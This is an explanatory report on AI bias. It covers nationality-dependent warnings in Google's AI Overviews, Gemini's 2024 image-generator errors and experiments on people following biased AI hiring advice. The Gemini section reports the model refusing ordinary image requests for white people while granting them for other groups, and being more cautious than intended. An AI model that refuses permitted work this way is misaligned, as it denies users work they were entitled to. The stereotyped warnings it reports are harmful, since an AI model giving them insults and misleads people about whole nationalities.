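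A bad answer can also meet the criteria. One example is replying to the original request with "Because you're autistic, I'd suggest staying at home." The user mentioned autism, it has some bearing on a night in a loud bar, and the reply is open about using it. But the reply puts an assumption about autistic people ahead of what the user said they wanted, as Claude 3.5 Haiku often seemed to do with invitations. The requirement for specific consent comes closest to ruling this reply out, because the user gave a reason to avoid noise but not to avoid colleagues.

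## Incidents in products open to the public

In those audits, researchers chose every request and usually sent it directly to a model. The public uses finished products, which combine a model with a search engine, safety checks and other software. When a product gives someone an offensive answer, the evidence is usually a screenshot on social media, a reporter's attempt to repeat the request, and a statement from the company. Such reports can reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, but they are not designed to measure anything.

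In August 2026 the product was AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. Search engines used to look for the words "I'm alone with a Norwegian" on web pages, but AI Overviews may answer them as if a person had said them. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) had described this behaviour in June, when a user searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed to flirt. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational search page, and the separate Gemini chatbot. Some press reports called all three products "Gemini", which makes their tests harder to compare.

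### The nationality searches of August 2026

A Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overview responded differently to "I'm alone with a..." depending on the group named. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, written for the technology site Futurism. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the AI Overview told them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with another person is a concern only if you feel threatened. A search about an Indian produced a similar warning, while a search about a Briton produced advice to offer tea and mention the weather.

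The same day, Google replied on X that results for this type of search "are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that results for nationality searches became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, but that a search about someone from the US city of Virginia Beach still brought the warning.

A similar incident followed in French search results, where Google had introduced AI answers only that summer (RTL, *Google répond à vos questions avec l'IA*, 2026). On 23 August, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches, one about being alone with an Italian and one about being alone with an Algerian. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) quotes both answers. The answer about the Italian told her to enjoy the Italian charm but to listen to her intuition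 if she didn't feel safe. The answer about the Algerian gave her the police number and an emergency text number in case she felt in danger.

Both answers therefore mentioned safety, but they differed in how prominently they did so and in whether they gave the searcher a number to call. The reported contrast grew as the story spread. *« Je suis seule avec un Algérien »* (Adil, 2026) quotes a passage about charm, lively conversation and seduction from the answer about the Italian, but not the advice about intuition. Saliou and Adil both write that the story began with the video, although Google had admitted the fault three days earlier.

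The regional newspaper Charente Libre entered the same sentence into AI Mode, changing only the man's origin. The table shows the answers reported in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026).

| "I'm alone with a..." (in French) | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| Moroccan | A question about whether she felt threatened, two emergency numbers and a helpline for women facing violence |
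| Algerian | Advice to go somewhere lit or into an open shop and to alert a friend or relative, with emergency numbers |
| Nigerian | Advice to go to a public place or a room that locks, and not to share money, bank details or identity documents |
| Spaniard | Questions about whether she wanted to chat, work, flirt or learn the language, and a Spanish phrase for offering a coffee or a beer |
| Salvadoran | An "excellent opportunity" to discover a culture, with food, coffee and volcanoes as topics |
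| Mexican | A question about whether the situation was romantic, friendly or professional |
| Frenchman | A date |
| Corsican | The possibility that she meant a Cursinu, a Corsican breed of dog |

On 25 August the French technology site Next published a wider test of the Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Saliou, who reported the results, found that all three, to varying degrees, favoured the Western nationalities in the test and disfavoured several African ones. The Roma were the only group that all three portrayed as dangerous. According to Hajdari, in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, only Gemini responded to the bare statement, and Next had to rephrase it as a direct question to get comparable answers from ChatGPT and Claude.

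Some answers did not follow this pattern. HuffPost found that a search about a Haitian returned the answer that a person's origin makes no difference to being alone with them. Hajdari adds that by 26 August, HuffPost's earlier prompts no longer gave the same results, and Google's AI asked for more context or answered in general terms.

### Whether the word "alone" explains the warnings

According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. The public reply on X, as Hajdari quotes it, gave no cause. The explanation is at least partly plausible, because someone who types that they are alone with a person may be frightened, and Google has good reason to offer help quickly. The warning about Virginia Beach also fits this explanation, since people from there are not the target of any familiar ethnic stereotype.

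But every search contained the word "alone", including those about Britons and Italians, so the word can explain the different answers only in combination with the nationality. Suppose a safety check adds up points for risky words and shows a warning at 50 or more. "Alone with" counts for 40, "Briton" for 2 and "Indian" for 15. The search about the Briton scores 42 and the one about the Indian scores 55, so only the second brings up a warning. Without "alone", neither search would reach 50. Google could then truthfully say that "alone" had triggered the warning, although the two searches differed only in nationality.

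The content of the answers also counts against the explanation. A check for people who are alone and afraid would not need to mention bank details, but AI Mode mentioned them for the Nigerian, which looks much more like the stereotype of the Nigerian fraudster. The friendly answer for the Salvadoran is hard to explain if the warnings reflect crime rates, since El Salvador had one of the world's highest murder rates only a decade earlier. A model trained on French text would have learned from much more writing, some of it hostile, about Moroccans and Algerians than about Salvadorans.

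Next's results support the same conclusion, because ChatGPT and Claude favoured Western nationalities without using Google's safety flag. All three models learned from large amounts of web text, so shared associations are a likelier cause of the difference than the flag, which probably affected how dramatically it showed. Google accepts that language models can reproduce stereotypes in their training data, according to Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026).

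An outsider could test Google's explanation by dropping the word "alone". If "I'm with an Algerian" and "I'm with an Italian" brought equally friendly answers, "alone" would be at least a necessary part of the cause. The headline of Imperatrice (2026), *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, omits "alone", but headline writers shorten phrases, so this is weak evidence that the warning appeared without it.

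### Two questions about doctors

Google had given a different explanation a few weeks earlier. In late July, users complained that the AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" differed in style. Katie Miller, a former communications director to the US vice president, called the response "peak woke". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google replied on X that the AI Overview seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", that this did not happen for all queries, and that the Gemini chatbot did not respond this way.

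Search results can account for a difference between two groups, because changing "white" to "black" in a query changes which pages the search engine finds before the model writes anything. Pages about Black patients who want a Black doctor might discuss mistrust after past mistreatment, while pages about white patients who want a white doctor might be hospital rules on people who refuse to be treated by certain staff. A model that summarised each set faithfully would write different answers. Anyone can check this explanation by reading the pages the AI Overview links to, but nobody outside Google can inspect its safety flag.

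Equal treatment is also harder to define here. A man is no more likely to need a police number beside his name because he is Moroccan, whereas the two patients may have different reasons for their preference. Answers that give those reasons and apply the same standard to both patients could be fair even if the wording differs, but it would be unfair to approve of one preference and condemn the other without explanation.

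Google may still be responsible when the fault in an AI Overview comes from web pages, because its software chooses the pages and writes the summary. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*).

### A correction that produced false pictures

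In February 2024, a correction for stereotypes in Gemini's image generator caused a new error. Users who asked for pictures of America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers in 1943 got almost only Black, Asian, Indigenous and other non-white people. Gemini also refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups, as Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reported. Google suspended the feature for pictures of people three weeks after launching it. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, conservative commentators treated the generated pictures as proof of a hidden political agenda.

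GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race* quotes the two causes Google gave for Gemini's errors. Google's developers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than the developers intended and refused some prompts entirely.

The first cause shows how correcting one error can introduce another. A request for "a nurse" leaves the person's sex and ethnicity open, and an instruction to vary the people stops the generator from drawing the same kind of nurse every time. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" leaves much less open, but the software doesn't distinguish the two kinds of request, so it applies the same instruction and produces a historically false picture.

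The total number of errors may still fall. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 900 are open and 100 are historical. Before the correction, the generator draws a stereotype for 60% of the open requests and makes a historical mistake in 2% of the historical ones, for a total of 540 + 2 = 542 errors. Afterwards the rates are 5% and 80%, for a total of 45 + 80 = 125. The correction has removed more than three quarters of the errors, but historical mistakes have risen from 2 to 80. A picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform is also far more likely to go viral than another picture of a white doctor, so people who judged the product by its incidents would think it had become much worse.

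People disagreed about whom the error had wronged. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that some coverage turned a refusal to show white people into a story about the unfair portrayal of people of colour as Nazis. Gemini did both, in response to different requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offence to users "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*).

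A narrow fix has fewer side effects but leaves more of the original fault in place. After AI Overviews gave some absurd answers in May 2024, Google immediately blocked a false statement about Barack Obama because it violated company policy. To address other errors, Google made broader changes, such as detecting nonsensical questions better and relying less on posts from sites like Reddit, according to PBS's *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*.

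The 2026 repairs look narrow. By 23 August, Google had fixed English searches about nationalities but not the one about Virginia Beach, and the French searches still brought warnings. Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, reported in October that a Russian-language search about a Belarusian brought suggestions for spending time together, while one about an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people in the Caucasus, brought advice to find a crowded place or seek help. The answer about Uzbeks had changed from a warning to praise for their hospitality only in late September. Life.ru has an interest in embarrassing an American company, and its test was small, but the result is what one would expect if Google were fixing searches as complaints came in.

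One remedy would be to base the warning on signs of fear or threat in the search, then check that changing the nationality doesn't change the answer. For example, "I'm alone with a man and he won't let me leave" should bring up an emergency number wherever the man comes from. Switching off the warning for every search that contains "alone" would be worse, because some people who type it are in danger.

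### Users as testers

Companies rely on the public to find such faults, and users often notice them before the company does. After the 2024 pictures, Google's Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that he couldn't promise Gemini would never again produce offensive results, but that the company would act whenever it identified a problem, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

Users have advantages as testers. They see the finished product, with its search results and safety checks, and together they speak far more languages than a typical test covers. That range helps because many stereotypes appear in only a few languages, as *StereoTales* showed. Few developers outside Russia would have thought to try "Avar". Users also know which insults are common where they live.

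Some users test AI products carefully. *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (Mitra, 2026) describes how a researcher who studies search engines reproduced a warning about Muslims, then tried "christian" and "hindu", which did not seem to produce it. This comparison is the basic form of a paired audit. Mitra also explains why others got different results. Google's answers almost certainly vary with the place, the time and the user, and the model may choose among possible answers at random. An auditor would repeat each search many times to account for this variation, but a user usually tries it once.

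Selective sharing can make an unbiased system look biased. For example, a system might show a warning at random in 10% of answers, whatever the nationality. Suppose a thousand people each search for one European and one African nationality. In 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases, or about 90, only the African nationality gets the warning, and in about 90 others only the European one does. If people post only the first kind of result, social media will have about 90 screenshots that seem to show bias against African nationalities.

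The August searches are unlikely to be an illusion of this kind. In Charente Libre's test, three of the eight men got emergency advice, and they were the only Africans. If three of the eight had been picked at random, the chance of picking exactly those three would have been 1 in 56. The newspaper may have left out answers that weakened the contrast, which would make chance a more plausible explanation. But the German broadcaster DW also got warnings about Indian, Colombian and South African men and not about German or British ones, according to Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026), and Google agreed that something was wrong. Selective sharing has probably still distorted the apparent size of the gap and the list of groups affected.

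That list depends partly on who has an audience. A political adviser publicised the answers about doctors, and a comedian publicised those about Algerians. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* covered screenshots of two searches. The one about a Muslim brought advice to leave or call 911 if the user felt unsafe, while the one about an Israeli brought the reply that an Israeli is an individual like anyone else. The Roma were the only group that all three chatbots in Next's test treated as dangerous, but they did not feature in the video that made the story famous. Saliou describes prejudice against them as common and little known. A group without a well-known advocate may wait longer for its own patch.

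### What incident reports can't measure

A reproduced screenshot establishes that the product gave a certain answer, and the place where the answer appeared shows who could have seen it. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* points out that AI Overviews reach a very wide public, including children, who use Google on school devices and phones with no age check specific to AI. Google's replies are also on record. In these cases it conceded the fault within a day or so, partly explained it and changed some of the answers.

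Screenshots can't show how often the fault occurs, because nobody records the searches that brought an ordinary answer. It isn't clear that people made such searches before the story broke. In 2024 an AI Overview gave a notorious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", and Google explained in its blog post *AI Overviews* that practically no one had asked the question until screenshots went viral. The same may be true of "I'm alone with an Algerian". After 23 August most of the people who typed it were probably testing Google, so their searches are little evidence of ordinary use. Publicity also changes what is being tested, because every news article about the phrase becomes another page that an AI Overview can draw on.

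Public databases collect these reports but can't add information that the reports lack. The AI Incident Database groups press articles about the same event. It files the 2024 pictures under misinformation, so a count of its discrimination entries would miss them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels some of its summaries as AI-generated, including OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). That summary treats reputational harm and allegations of political bias as enough to make an event an incident. A rise in entries could mean that AI has become more biased, that more people use it or that journalists have become more interested in it.

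Systematic searches give a better estimate of how often such incidents occur. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, simulated searches by people interested in conspiracy theories and examined both the AI Overviews and the ordinary links. The same approach would work for nationalities, if each search were repeated many times for every country and in several languages. It would measure the share of answers that contain a warning, but Google would still have to disclose how many people make these searches.

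Even that would not measure the harm. The number of people who act on a biased warning is

searches × share of answers with a warning × share of readers who act on it

If people make 10,000 genuine searches a day, 30% of the answers contain warnings and 1 in 100 readers of those warnings acts on them, then 30 people a day act on a warning. If only 100 of the searches were genuine, about one person would do so every three days. An incident report contains none of these three numbers. It does establish representational harm, because a Moroccan who reads an answer that gives a police number because of his nationality is insulted whether or not anyone calls it. But a screenshot cannot show whether a woman left a room, cancelled a date or called the police because of the answer, or laughed and closed the page.

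## Experiments on decisions made with biased advice

Researchers can measure the effect of biased advice, which an incident report leaves open, by comparing the decisions people make with and without it. Most of these experiments use hiring decisions, where the usual safeguard is human review. In a University of Washington announcement, doctoral student Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. That review protects applicants from biased advice only if the reviewers notice and correct it.

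### Why people follow bad advice

Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. Psychologists studied it in pilots and hospital staff, under the name automation bias, long before chatbots existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reviews that research and describes two kinds of mistake, errors of omission and errors of commission. A recruiter makes the first kind by missing a forged diploma because the program did not flag it, and the second by rejecting a good applicant because the program gave them a low score.

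One proposed reason people follow biased advice is that it saves effort. Suppose a program judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly, and checking each one takes a minute. A recruiter may think it worth accepting 10 errors to save 100 minutes, but if all 10 errors concern a minority of 20 applicants, the program has misjudged half of that group.

Anchoring can affect even a recruiter who checks the program's score. People's estimates of a number tend to stay close to the first number they see. For example, a recruiter who would have given an applicant 80 out of 100 might see the program's score of 70, think it is too low, and settle on 75, which still leaves the applicant 5 points worse off. The effect seems to be stronger when people are unsure of the right answer.

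People may also believe that machines are impartial, and so have less reason to look for prejudice in their output. This belief can suit prejudiced people, because it lets them follow a biased score without feeling responsible for the result. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who found no general automation bias. They did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

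These explanations predict different behaviour. People who want to save effort would follow biased advice whichever group it favours, while people who follow only advice that fits a stereotype would resist it when the bias is reversed.

### Five CVs and four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested biased advice in both directions. Their results cover 528 people in the United States and 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and had to choose three candidates to interview. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, of which eight were well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

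All the candidates were men. Two were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. Their names and their membership of student and ethnic associations indicated their race. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could choose four of similar quality for each job. The fifth CV was for a different occupation, which helped to hide the purpose of the study and to catch people who weren't paying attention. The researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which participants chose this CV, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations.

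Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick either two White men and one other candidate, or one White man and two others. The researchers therefore measured how often White men were the majority of those chosen.

Participants first completed a scenario without AI advice. In the other three, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross beside each CV showed the AI's recommendation. The advice was neutral in one scenario, recommending one White and one non-White candidate, moderately biased in another, and severely biased in the third. For some participants the bias fitted American stereotypes about race and status, and for others it was reversed. Including neutral advice and no advice, there were six conditions.

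The team based the moderate bias on results from real models. They ran the three CV-ranking models from Wilson and Caliskan's audit on the new CVs and calculated the proportion of White candidates in the top 10% for each job description. For the well-paid jobs, this was 83.5% in comparisons with Black candidates, 76.5% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. The simulated AI then favoured White candidates at these rates, or the other group at the same rates in the reversed version.

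The researchers set the severe bias themselves to test how far people would follow extreme advice. The AI recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other.

The study labels the biased conditions by whether they fit stereotypes, which is confusing for the poorly paid jobs. For those jobs, the severe advice labelled as stereotyped favoured non-White candidates, but the moderate advice with the same label favoured White men, because the real models had. The table therefore sorts the conditions by which group the advice favoured. It gives the percentage of cases in which the advice favoured White candidates and the estimated percentage in which people chose mostly White candidates.

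| Advice | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, poorly paid jobs | People, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate, for the others | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Severe, for the others | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

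Without advice, or with neutral advice, people showed no reliable preference for either group. The drop to 41.4% for poorly paid jobs could be due to chance. With moderately biased advice, people's choices stayed within about 6 percentage points of the AI's. With severely biased advice, they were slightly less biased than the AI, but still chose the group it favoured about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs.

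Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and the two unbiased conditions were too uncertain to rule out chance. The results for severely biased advice were clear in every comparison. They also count against selective adherence as the main explanation here, because participants followed advice favouring Black, Asian and Hispanic men about as closely as advice favouring White men.

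For a well-paid job, severe advice in favour of White candidates raised each White man's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% and lowered each of the other two men's chances from about 75% to 55%, a large loss for someone equally qualified. The 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the people chosen were White, because a shortlist of three qualified men could include at most two White men.

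### How much weight the advice carried

A simple calculation shows how strong this influence was. Treat the final decision as a mixture of what people would have chosen alone and what the AI recommended:

decision = (1 − w) × own choice + w × advice

Here w is the weight people give the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they copy it. Suppose people would choose 50:50 on their own, the advice always favours one group, and they choose that group 90% of the time after seeing it. Then 90 = (1 − w) × 50 + w × 100, which gives w = 40 / 50 = 0.8. The same calculation gave a reliance of one half for the recruiter who moved halfway towards a program's shortlist.

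The calculation is a simplification. Wilson and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the choices and compared the conditions. A single weight also hides differences between people. If 80 people out of 100 copied the advice and the other 20 ignored it, the result would be 80 + 10 = 90, the same as if everyone had given the advice a weight of 0.8.

The same weight also does not fit every condition. With moderate advice that favours White candidates 73.7% of the time, a weight of 0.8 predicts 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 73.7 = 69%, but people chose mostly White candidates 75% of the time. They may have been more suspicious of extreme advice, though a difference of this size could also be due to chance.

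### When people doubted the advice

After the last scenario, participants rated the quality of the AI's recommendations and how important these had been to their decisions. People who rated the advice more highly tended to follow it more, but a low opinion of it did not reliably protect people from its influence. Among participants who rated its quality as poor, severe advice against White candidates for well-paid jobs still made a White majority about 45 percentage points less likely, compared with no advice.

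The direction of the bias mattered most for people who said the advice had been unimportant. When severely biased advice fitted the stereotype, recommending White men for the well-paid jobs and the others for the poorly paid ones, these people's choices moved by 4 points on average. When the advice reversed the stereotype, their choices moved by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice and discount it, but miss one they don't expect. Wilson told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

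This explanation is plausible but tentative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis in which the researchers searched many factors for those that best predicted people's choices. Each participant also saw the bias in only one direction, so the two figures describe different people. Those who spotted the familiar bias may have ignored the advice and then accurately called it unimportant, while the others may have followed it without realising how much it affected them.

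A single shortlist also gives a reviewer very little evidence of bias. If an unbiased program picked two of the four qualified candidates at random, it would pick both White men one time in six, and two men from the same group one time in three. Each participant saw only one severely biased scenario, so even an alert participant could not have been sure that anything was wrong. General doubt about AI doesn't help much either, because the reviewer still doesn't know which recommendations to reverse. A reviewer would be more likely to detect the problem in a summary of the program's last hundred shortlists.

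### What the implicit association test changed

Participants also took a roughly five-minute Implicit Association Test on race and social status, some before they looked at CVs and others afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotyped choices. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and their preference for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. For Asian candidates, the difference appeared in poorly paid jobs instead, where the preference for them was 12.6% lower.

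The University of Washington's announcement describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which is more than the evidence supports. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but none of the differences for individual groups and jobs was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not find that the change depended on the AI's advice. A shift towards Black candidates for well-paid jobs would have countered advice that favoured White men, but reinforced advice that favoured Black men. The result suggests that the test made people think about stereotypes rather than teaching them to resist AI.

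A person's score on the test did not predict their choices. Other reminders about stereotypes might work equally well, and Wilson and colleagues recommend trying them.

### Earlier experiments with mixed results

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used a task with correct answers. Participants read eight real biographies, for example of four surgeons and four physicians, and had to pick out the four surgeons. Each set had equal numbers of men and women. The researchers removed the names, but words such as "she" still revealed each person's sex.

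Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of three programs. One program chose at random. The second, a bag-of-words model, used the words in each biography but not their order. The third was a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns. The recommendations looked the same on screen whichever program had made them.

The table shows the gender gap for three of the six occupations. The gap is the percentage of women correctly identified minus the percentage of men, so a positive figure favours women. An asterisk marks a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

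| Who decided | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with bag-of-words model | +15* | −16* | +7 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13* | +3 |

Advice from the bag-of-words model kept the gap for paralegals and seems to have created one for surgeons. Advice from the neural network reduced people's bias, even for paralegals, where the network's own gap was slightly larger than theirs. This is hard to explain if people simply absorb the bias in the advice they get.

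People relied more on the bag-of-words model, which explains part of the difference. They accepted its wrong recommendations 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. They were also more accurate with its help, so an employer might have to choose between more accurate and less biased decisions. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's choices made more intuitive sense to people, but they did not test this, and participants saw no explanation for either model's choices.

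The program that gave random advice had no significant gap for surgeons, but people who used it identified male surgeons at a rate 13 points higher than female ones. The gap for teachers was also smaller with random advice. Either seeing any recommendation changes how people work, or the gaps vary considerably between groups of participants. In both cases, some of the neural network's apparent benefit may not be due to the network.

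Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people partly resisted biased scores. They asked 260 German speakers to help choose an AI manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight men's photos, names, ages and careers, and a suitability score that they could change with a slider. Half the participants saw unbiased scores. For the other half, the program scored applicants with a Turkish background 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them in its final two.

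People made more changes to the biased scores than to the unbiased ones. Overall, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans', although individuals made changes in both directions. The bias had a small effect, accounting for under 2% of the variation in how much people changed the scores. More people were also dissatisfied with the final two when the scores were biased.

When the researchers asked directly, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores (41%) said the program favoured Germans. In the unbiased group, 15 people said the same, so some of the 54 may have been guessing. People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. Someone can see that one applicant deserves a higher score without realising that the program has marked down everyone with a Turkish name, and so may correct only the scores they look at closely.

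Support for selective adherence was limited. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but these feelings explained only about 5% of the differences in who noticed. People with more positive feelings made slightly larger corrections for the manager's job. Scores on a questionnaire about prejudice against Turkish managers did not predict any outcome.

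The design of the task may explain much of the difference from Wilson's results. The German participants saw numerical scores, and could compare a Turkish applicant with a German one who had almost the same career but scored 10% more. Wilson's participants saw only a tick or a cross, and any program that recommends two of four equally good candidates has to leave two out. The German study also measured changes to scores, which don't show whom people would have hired. The researchers had fixed the final two in advance, so participants couldn't change them.

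### A slant that involves no social group

Advice can also change decisions when its slant has nothing to do with a social group. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. Some read a customer's review and others read a language model's summary of it. People said they would buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 1.6 times as likely. Alessa and colleagues had picked summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, as they told the paper's reviewers. Such errors made up only about 4% of the product summaries for each of the four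 models in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, where the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment is good evidence that a slanted summary can make people more willing to buy a product, but it doesn't show that AI summaries generally make people buy more.

### How far the results apply to real hiring

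The most important limit on Wilson's experiment is that the four main candidates were equally good. The CVs gave people no strong reason to prefer one group, so the AI's recommendations clearly influenced their choices. But the AI's tick was often the only thing separating two candidates, and even someone with little faith in AI might reasonably use it to break a tie. Real applicants differ more, and a clearly better CV might outweigh the recommendation. The 90% figure is therefore probably close to the most that biased advice could do, and such advice should have the largest effect among applicants who are hard to tell apart.

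The AI was also simulated. This let Wilson and colleagues control each recommendation and test biases that no current product has, but participants couldn't request explanations or become familiar with the program over months of use. The participants were online volunteers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. Hiring experience made no clear difference to their choices, but the researchers did not select professional recruiters, and the largest group, 39% of participants, reported only a small amount of experience. In the instructions, the researchers also said they wanted to know whether AI could make hiring more efficient, which may have encouraged some people to use it.

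The four-minute limit could make the results overstate or understate how much recruiters rely on AI. Wilson and colleagues gave people about a minute for each qualified candidate to match real screening. Participants with more time might have relied less on the AI. But a recruiter with 200 CVs to read in a morning has even less time for each one, and may be more tired by the end.

Nobody got or lost a job in any of these experiments. Recruiters who have to work with the person they choose, or defend the choice to a manager or a court, have more reason to check the advice. They may also find it safer to agree with the program, because they can blame it if the choice turns out badly. An online experiment can't show which of these pressures is stronger. Records from the Danish recruitment platform that Kaya and Bogers studied suggest the opposite of Wilson's results.

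Wilson's participants always decided without AI before they received its advice, so the experiment also can't show whether biased advice would still affect their judgement after they stopped receiving it.

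## Experiments on whether users take on the bias

A recruiter who follows a program's biased advice may go back to judging applicants fairly once the advice stops, or may have learned the program's preferences and keep applying them. Researchers test for this by giving people biased advice on some cases and then having them judge new cases without advice. Most of these experiments use simple tasks with known right answers, so that learned errors are easy to count.

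A bias that people keep could also return to a machine, if their decisions and writing become the data that trains the next system.

### Errors that remain after the AI is off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome and taught people to diagnose it from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule.) The task was easy for people working alone, who misjudged samples with 40% dark cells only about 6% of the time and made even fewer mistakes on the rest.

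Other participants saw a label above each picture with the diagnosis of a simulated AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells. In one experiment, 100 people judged the 60 samples with labels and then 25 more without them, while another 99 worked alone throughout. On samples with 40% dark cells, people with labels made errors 35% of the time, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the labels disappeared, the figures were 18% and 5%, so the gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 13.

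Five of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so nobody could classify them correctly, and the AI had never given advice on them. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

In the next experiment, everyone worked both with and without the AI, but in different orders. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples, then on 33% when they worked alone, a drop that chance could explain. Those who started alone made errors on only 7%, but this rose to 37% once the labels appeared, so doing the task well by themselves first did not protect them.

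Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely at the pictures and needed time to start again, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results fit the second explanation better. Careless people would have made mistakes on all kinds of samples, but errors on the other kinds stayed rare. Carelessness also doesn't explain why people would sort an ambiguous sample the way the AI would have. Error rates varied widely between people. The average was 18%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so a minority must have made most of the errors.

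The paper describes this as an influence on behaviour "in the long term", but the participants worked without the AI in the same session, directly after working with it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite some evidence from practice, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. A single case study can't easily rule out other causes of the change.

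### A machine that learns from people, and people who learn from it

Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and back. Their study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and had 1,401 participants across its experiments.

In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the early trials.

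Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad, so the bias had grown from about 3 percentage points to about 15. The same network was 96% accurate when they trained it on the correct answers, so the bias came from the human answers.

The human answers were also right only 63% of the time, and this noise seems to explain the amplification. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with 3% changed to "more sad", its bias was exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every set. The majority answer was the only pattern it could learn, as with the program that classified every nurse as a woman.

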